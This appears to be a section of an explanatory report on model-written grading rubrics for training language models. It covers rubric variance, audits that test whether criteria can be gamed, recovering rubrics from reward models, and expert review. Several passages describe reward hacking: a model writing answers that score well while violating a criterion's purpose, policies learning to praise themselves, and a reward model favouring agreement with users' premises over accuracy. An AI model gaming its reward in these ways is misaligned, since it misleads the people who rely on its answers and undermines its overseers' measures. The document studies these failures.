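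Even when preferences come from people, they only weakly constrain a rubric, because very different rubrics can predict them about equally well. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of general criteria from six methods. One method's criteria applied to 3% of prompts on average, and judges using them picked the preferred answer 68.7% of the time. Another's applied to 82% of prompts, and judges using them picked the preferred answer 68.2% of the time. Preference data can rule out a bad rubric, but they leave the generator much freedom in what to include in a good one.

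### Does the author still matter?

Rezaei and colleagues also compared human-written rubrics with rubrics o3-mini wrote for the same prompts, without adding criteria during training. The human rubrics produced the better policy on seven of nine measures, but two of those seven were scores on other human-written rubrics, which favours the human rubrics. The largest gap on a public benchmark, 46.4 to 39.5 on AlpacaEval, vanished after the adjustment for length. This is modest evidence for human authors. Gunjal and colleagues had found physicians' rubrics no better than a model's when the model could see a reference answer.

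The same model writes a different rubric each time, even for the same task. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 explore a software project, read a description of a problem and write criteria for a good fix. GPT-5.4 then graded proposed fixes without running them. For 100 tasks, they generated three rubrics independently, and separately had GPT-5.4 grade the same fixes five times under one rubric.

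| | Same rubric, new verdicts | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of scores (0 to 1) | 0.020 | 0.081 |
| Agreement on the order of four fixes (Kendall's tau) | 0.96 | 0.73–0.75 |

A new rubric therefore changed the scores about four times as much as a new set of verdicts did. If there are no ties, two rubrics with a tau of 0.74 order about one pair of fixes in eight differently. The two clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues disagreed more often, but the notes in that study were often nearly equal in quality, while Gerek and colleagues deliberately included the best and worst fixes for each task.

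On average, the three sets of rubrics were about equally good at separating fixes that passed the project's tests from fixes that failed, but they differed on individual tasks, as equally qualified experts might. A developer who generates one rubric per prompt is therefore training on one of a range of plausible standards, picked by chance, just as a single expert's rubric reflects whoever happened to get the prompt.

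Averaging the scores from three rubrics would cut the standard deviation to about 0.047 if the differences are independent, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that the model makes every time. Gerek and colleagues told the model to write only criteria that any correct fix could meet, yet 47 of the 500 fixes that the projects' maintainers had accepted scored below 0.5. Some of those low scores may come from the judge or from real shortcomings in the fixes. The study concerned evaluation, so it doesn't show how much the variation would affect a trained policy.

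### Auditing and repairing a rubric

Nobody can read every generated criterion, so developers need other ways to check them. Roy and colleagues at Amazon extract about 20 general criteria from 1,000 pairs of answers, then check whether the criteria are well formed, whether different judges agree when using them, whether they help predict preferences, and how easily a model can game them.

To measure cheating, one model writes answers designed to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. An answer succeeds if the judge gives it at least 7 out of 10 and another model, which isn't shown the score, confirms that it violates the purpose. For the criterion "Explain how to take a temperature", such an answer might explain at length why accurate readings matter without saying how to take one.

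The researchers tried two kinds of repair. The first keeps only criteria on which the preferred answer usually scores higher. This excludes length, for example, because although many pairs differ in length, the longer answer is preferred only about half the time. The second rewrites criteria that are easy to game, for instance by adding a clause about what not to reward.

| Rubric | Preferences predicted | Cheating succeeds | Agreement between judges (alpha) |
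|---|---|---|---|
| As mined | 65.0% | 46.4% | 0.531 |
| Only criteria that favour preferred answers | 68.6% | 43.2% | 0.499 |
| Rewritten, with agreement protected | 64.9% | 36.0% | 0.519 |
| Rewritten, without that protection | 64.8% | 29.9% | 0.488 |

Each repair mostly improves what it targets. Rewriting the rubrics stops more than a fifth of the successful cheating but doesn't improve preference accuracy, so a developer who measured only accuracy would miss the benefit. Over a third of the cheating attempts still succeed. Roy and colleagues didn't train a policy on the repaired rubrics, and a policy trained for hundreds of updates might find exploits that the attacking model missed.

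Models carry out almost every step of this audit, including deciding what a criterion was meant to reward. People who checked the confirmed cases of cheating agreed with 72.7% of them. The audit can therefore find loopholes in a standard, but it can't establish that the standard is right.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI researchers have worked in the opposite direction. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, start with a reward model trained on people's choices and search for a written rubric that reproduces its behaviour. They look for the rubric that minimises

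$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{RM}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x),\; p_{\text{judge}}(y_1 > y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\right]$$

where *p*<sub>RM</sub> is the probability that the reward model gives to answer *y*<sub>1</sub> beating answer *y*<sub>2</sub>, and *p*<sub>judge</sub> is the same probability from a judge that uses the rubric. If the reward model favours the first answer with 80% probability, the judge should too. A model proposes rubrics, receives a reward for those that come close, and tries again with notes on what worked.

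They applied this to two reward models, one trained on ratings from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on ratings from experts who knew OpenAI's policies well. The first model's rubric put relevance and concrete results ahead of accuracy, and described the latter of those two priorities, concrete results, as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured accepting the user's premise and penalised too much caution. The second model's rubric put more weight on accuracy and penalised invented details. If a parent writes that their baby's fever is surely just teething, a policy trained on the first reward model might agree, while one trained on the second might correct them.

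This reveals value choices that would be hard to find among thousands of comparisons. The two groups rated different prompts and answers, however, so the comparison between them is not clean. The rubrics are also only approximate. Those for the ordinary users matched the reward model's choices about 76% of the time.

The search also moved away from explicit trade-offs. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had caps and vetoes, and later ones had percentage weights. The most accurate ones dropped most of these and left the judge to combine the criteria. A reader can see which criteria these rubrics include but not how much each one counts, a drawback they share with implicit aggregation. Sodhi and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether deleting an unwanted preference from such a rubric, then training on the edited rubric, would reliably remove that preference from the policy.

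### Keeping pace, or losing authority?

Supporters of model-written rubrics can argue that human authors have already lost much of their control. If doctors finish a rubric before training and the policy then learns to praise itself, the unchanged rubric stops measuring what the doctors cared about. Revising it may serve their intentions better than leaving it alone. The gains that Rezaei and colleagues found on held-out human rubrics support this view.

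The objection to model-written rubrics is that the reward deserved trust because a doctor who understood feverish babies had decided what counts. A parent or another doctor could ask her for her reasons. A model can also give reasons, but it can't lose a licence, and another run might have produced a different rubric with equally fluent reasons. When models write the rubric, apply it and check the results, no disagreement will reveal a blind spot they share.

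The claim that model-written rubrics keep pace with the policy is less well supported than it looks, because the rubric writers in these experiments were much stronger than the policies. GPT-5.1 wrote rubrics for a 14-billion-parameter model, and o3-mini wrote them for a 7-billion-parameter one. A developer training a frontier model would have to use that model, or one of similar ability, to write the rubrics. Such a rubric writer could still detect that the policy's answers had changed, but it might not be able to tell whether they had improved.

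Human judgment was also important outside the reward. Li and colleagues and Rezaei and colleagues could tell that their methods worked partly because people had written the criteria in some of the tests. If models wrote those too, a rising score would show only that the policy was getting better at meeting criteria written by models.

### Letting experts review the drafts

One compromise is to have models draft the criteria and experts correct them. Gerek and colleagues describe a project by Shi and colleagues in which a model wrote a rubric for each software bug after seeing the real fix. Developers then revised each rubric before it was used, in much the same way as physicians did for *MedRealMM*.

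There is little data on how much reviewers change model-written rubrics. The closest figure comes from Goel and colleagues, whose experts considered 84% of the model-written criteria necessary. At that rate, a strict reviewer might cut one or two criteria from a list of ten. The figure doesn't cover missing criteria or wrong weights. A reviewer who starts from a plausible list may also fail to notice what it lacks. Developers could test this by having some experts write their own list before they see the model's.

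Reviewers need to be able to add criteria and change their weights as well as veto them. A doctor who can only delete criteria can't add a missing one about calling an ambulance.

Human review is practical for rubrics that stay fixed. The medical part of RubricHub has about 30,000 prompts with over 30 criteria each, or some 900,000 criteria. At a minute per criterion, reviewing them would take 15,000 hours, or 57 hours for each of HealthBench's 262 physicians. But if the criteria changed at every update, training would have to pause each time for the physicians to review them.

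For those, experts could instead fix the trade-offs that no later criterion may overturn. ReVeR's scoring formula shows how:

$$S = \text{number of hard rules met} + \frac{\text{average score on the principles}}{101}$$

An answer gets one point for each hard rule it meets, and the judge scores each principle from 0 to 100. The principles together add less than one point, so they can never make up for breaking a hard rule. In ReVeR, a model decides which criteria are hard rules. A developer could reserve that decision for doctors and let a model add principles during training. If the doctors' only hard rule were to recommend urgent care, the answer that sends the parent there would always outscore the one that doesn't, however many principles the model added.

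But the doctors' influence would shrink as the policy improved. Once all sixteen answers send the parent to urgent care, they all get the same point for it, so GRPO's advantages depend entirely on the principles. The doctors' rule then only stops the policy from getting worse at sending babies to urgent care, and the model's principles determine which answers count as better.
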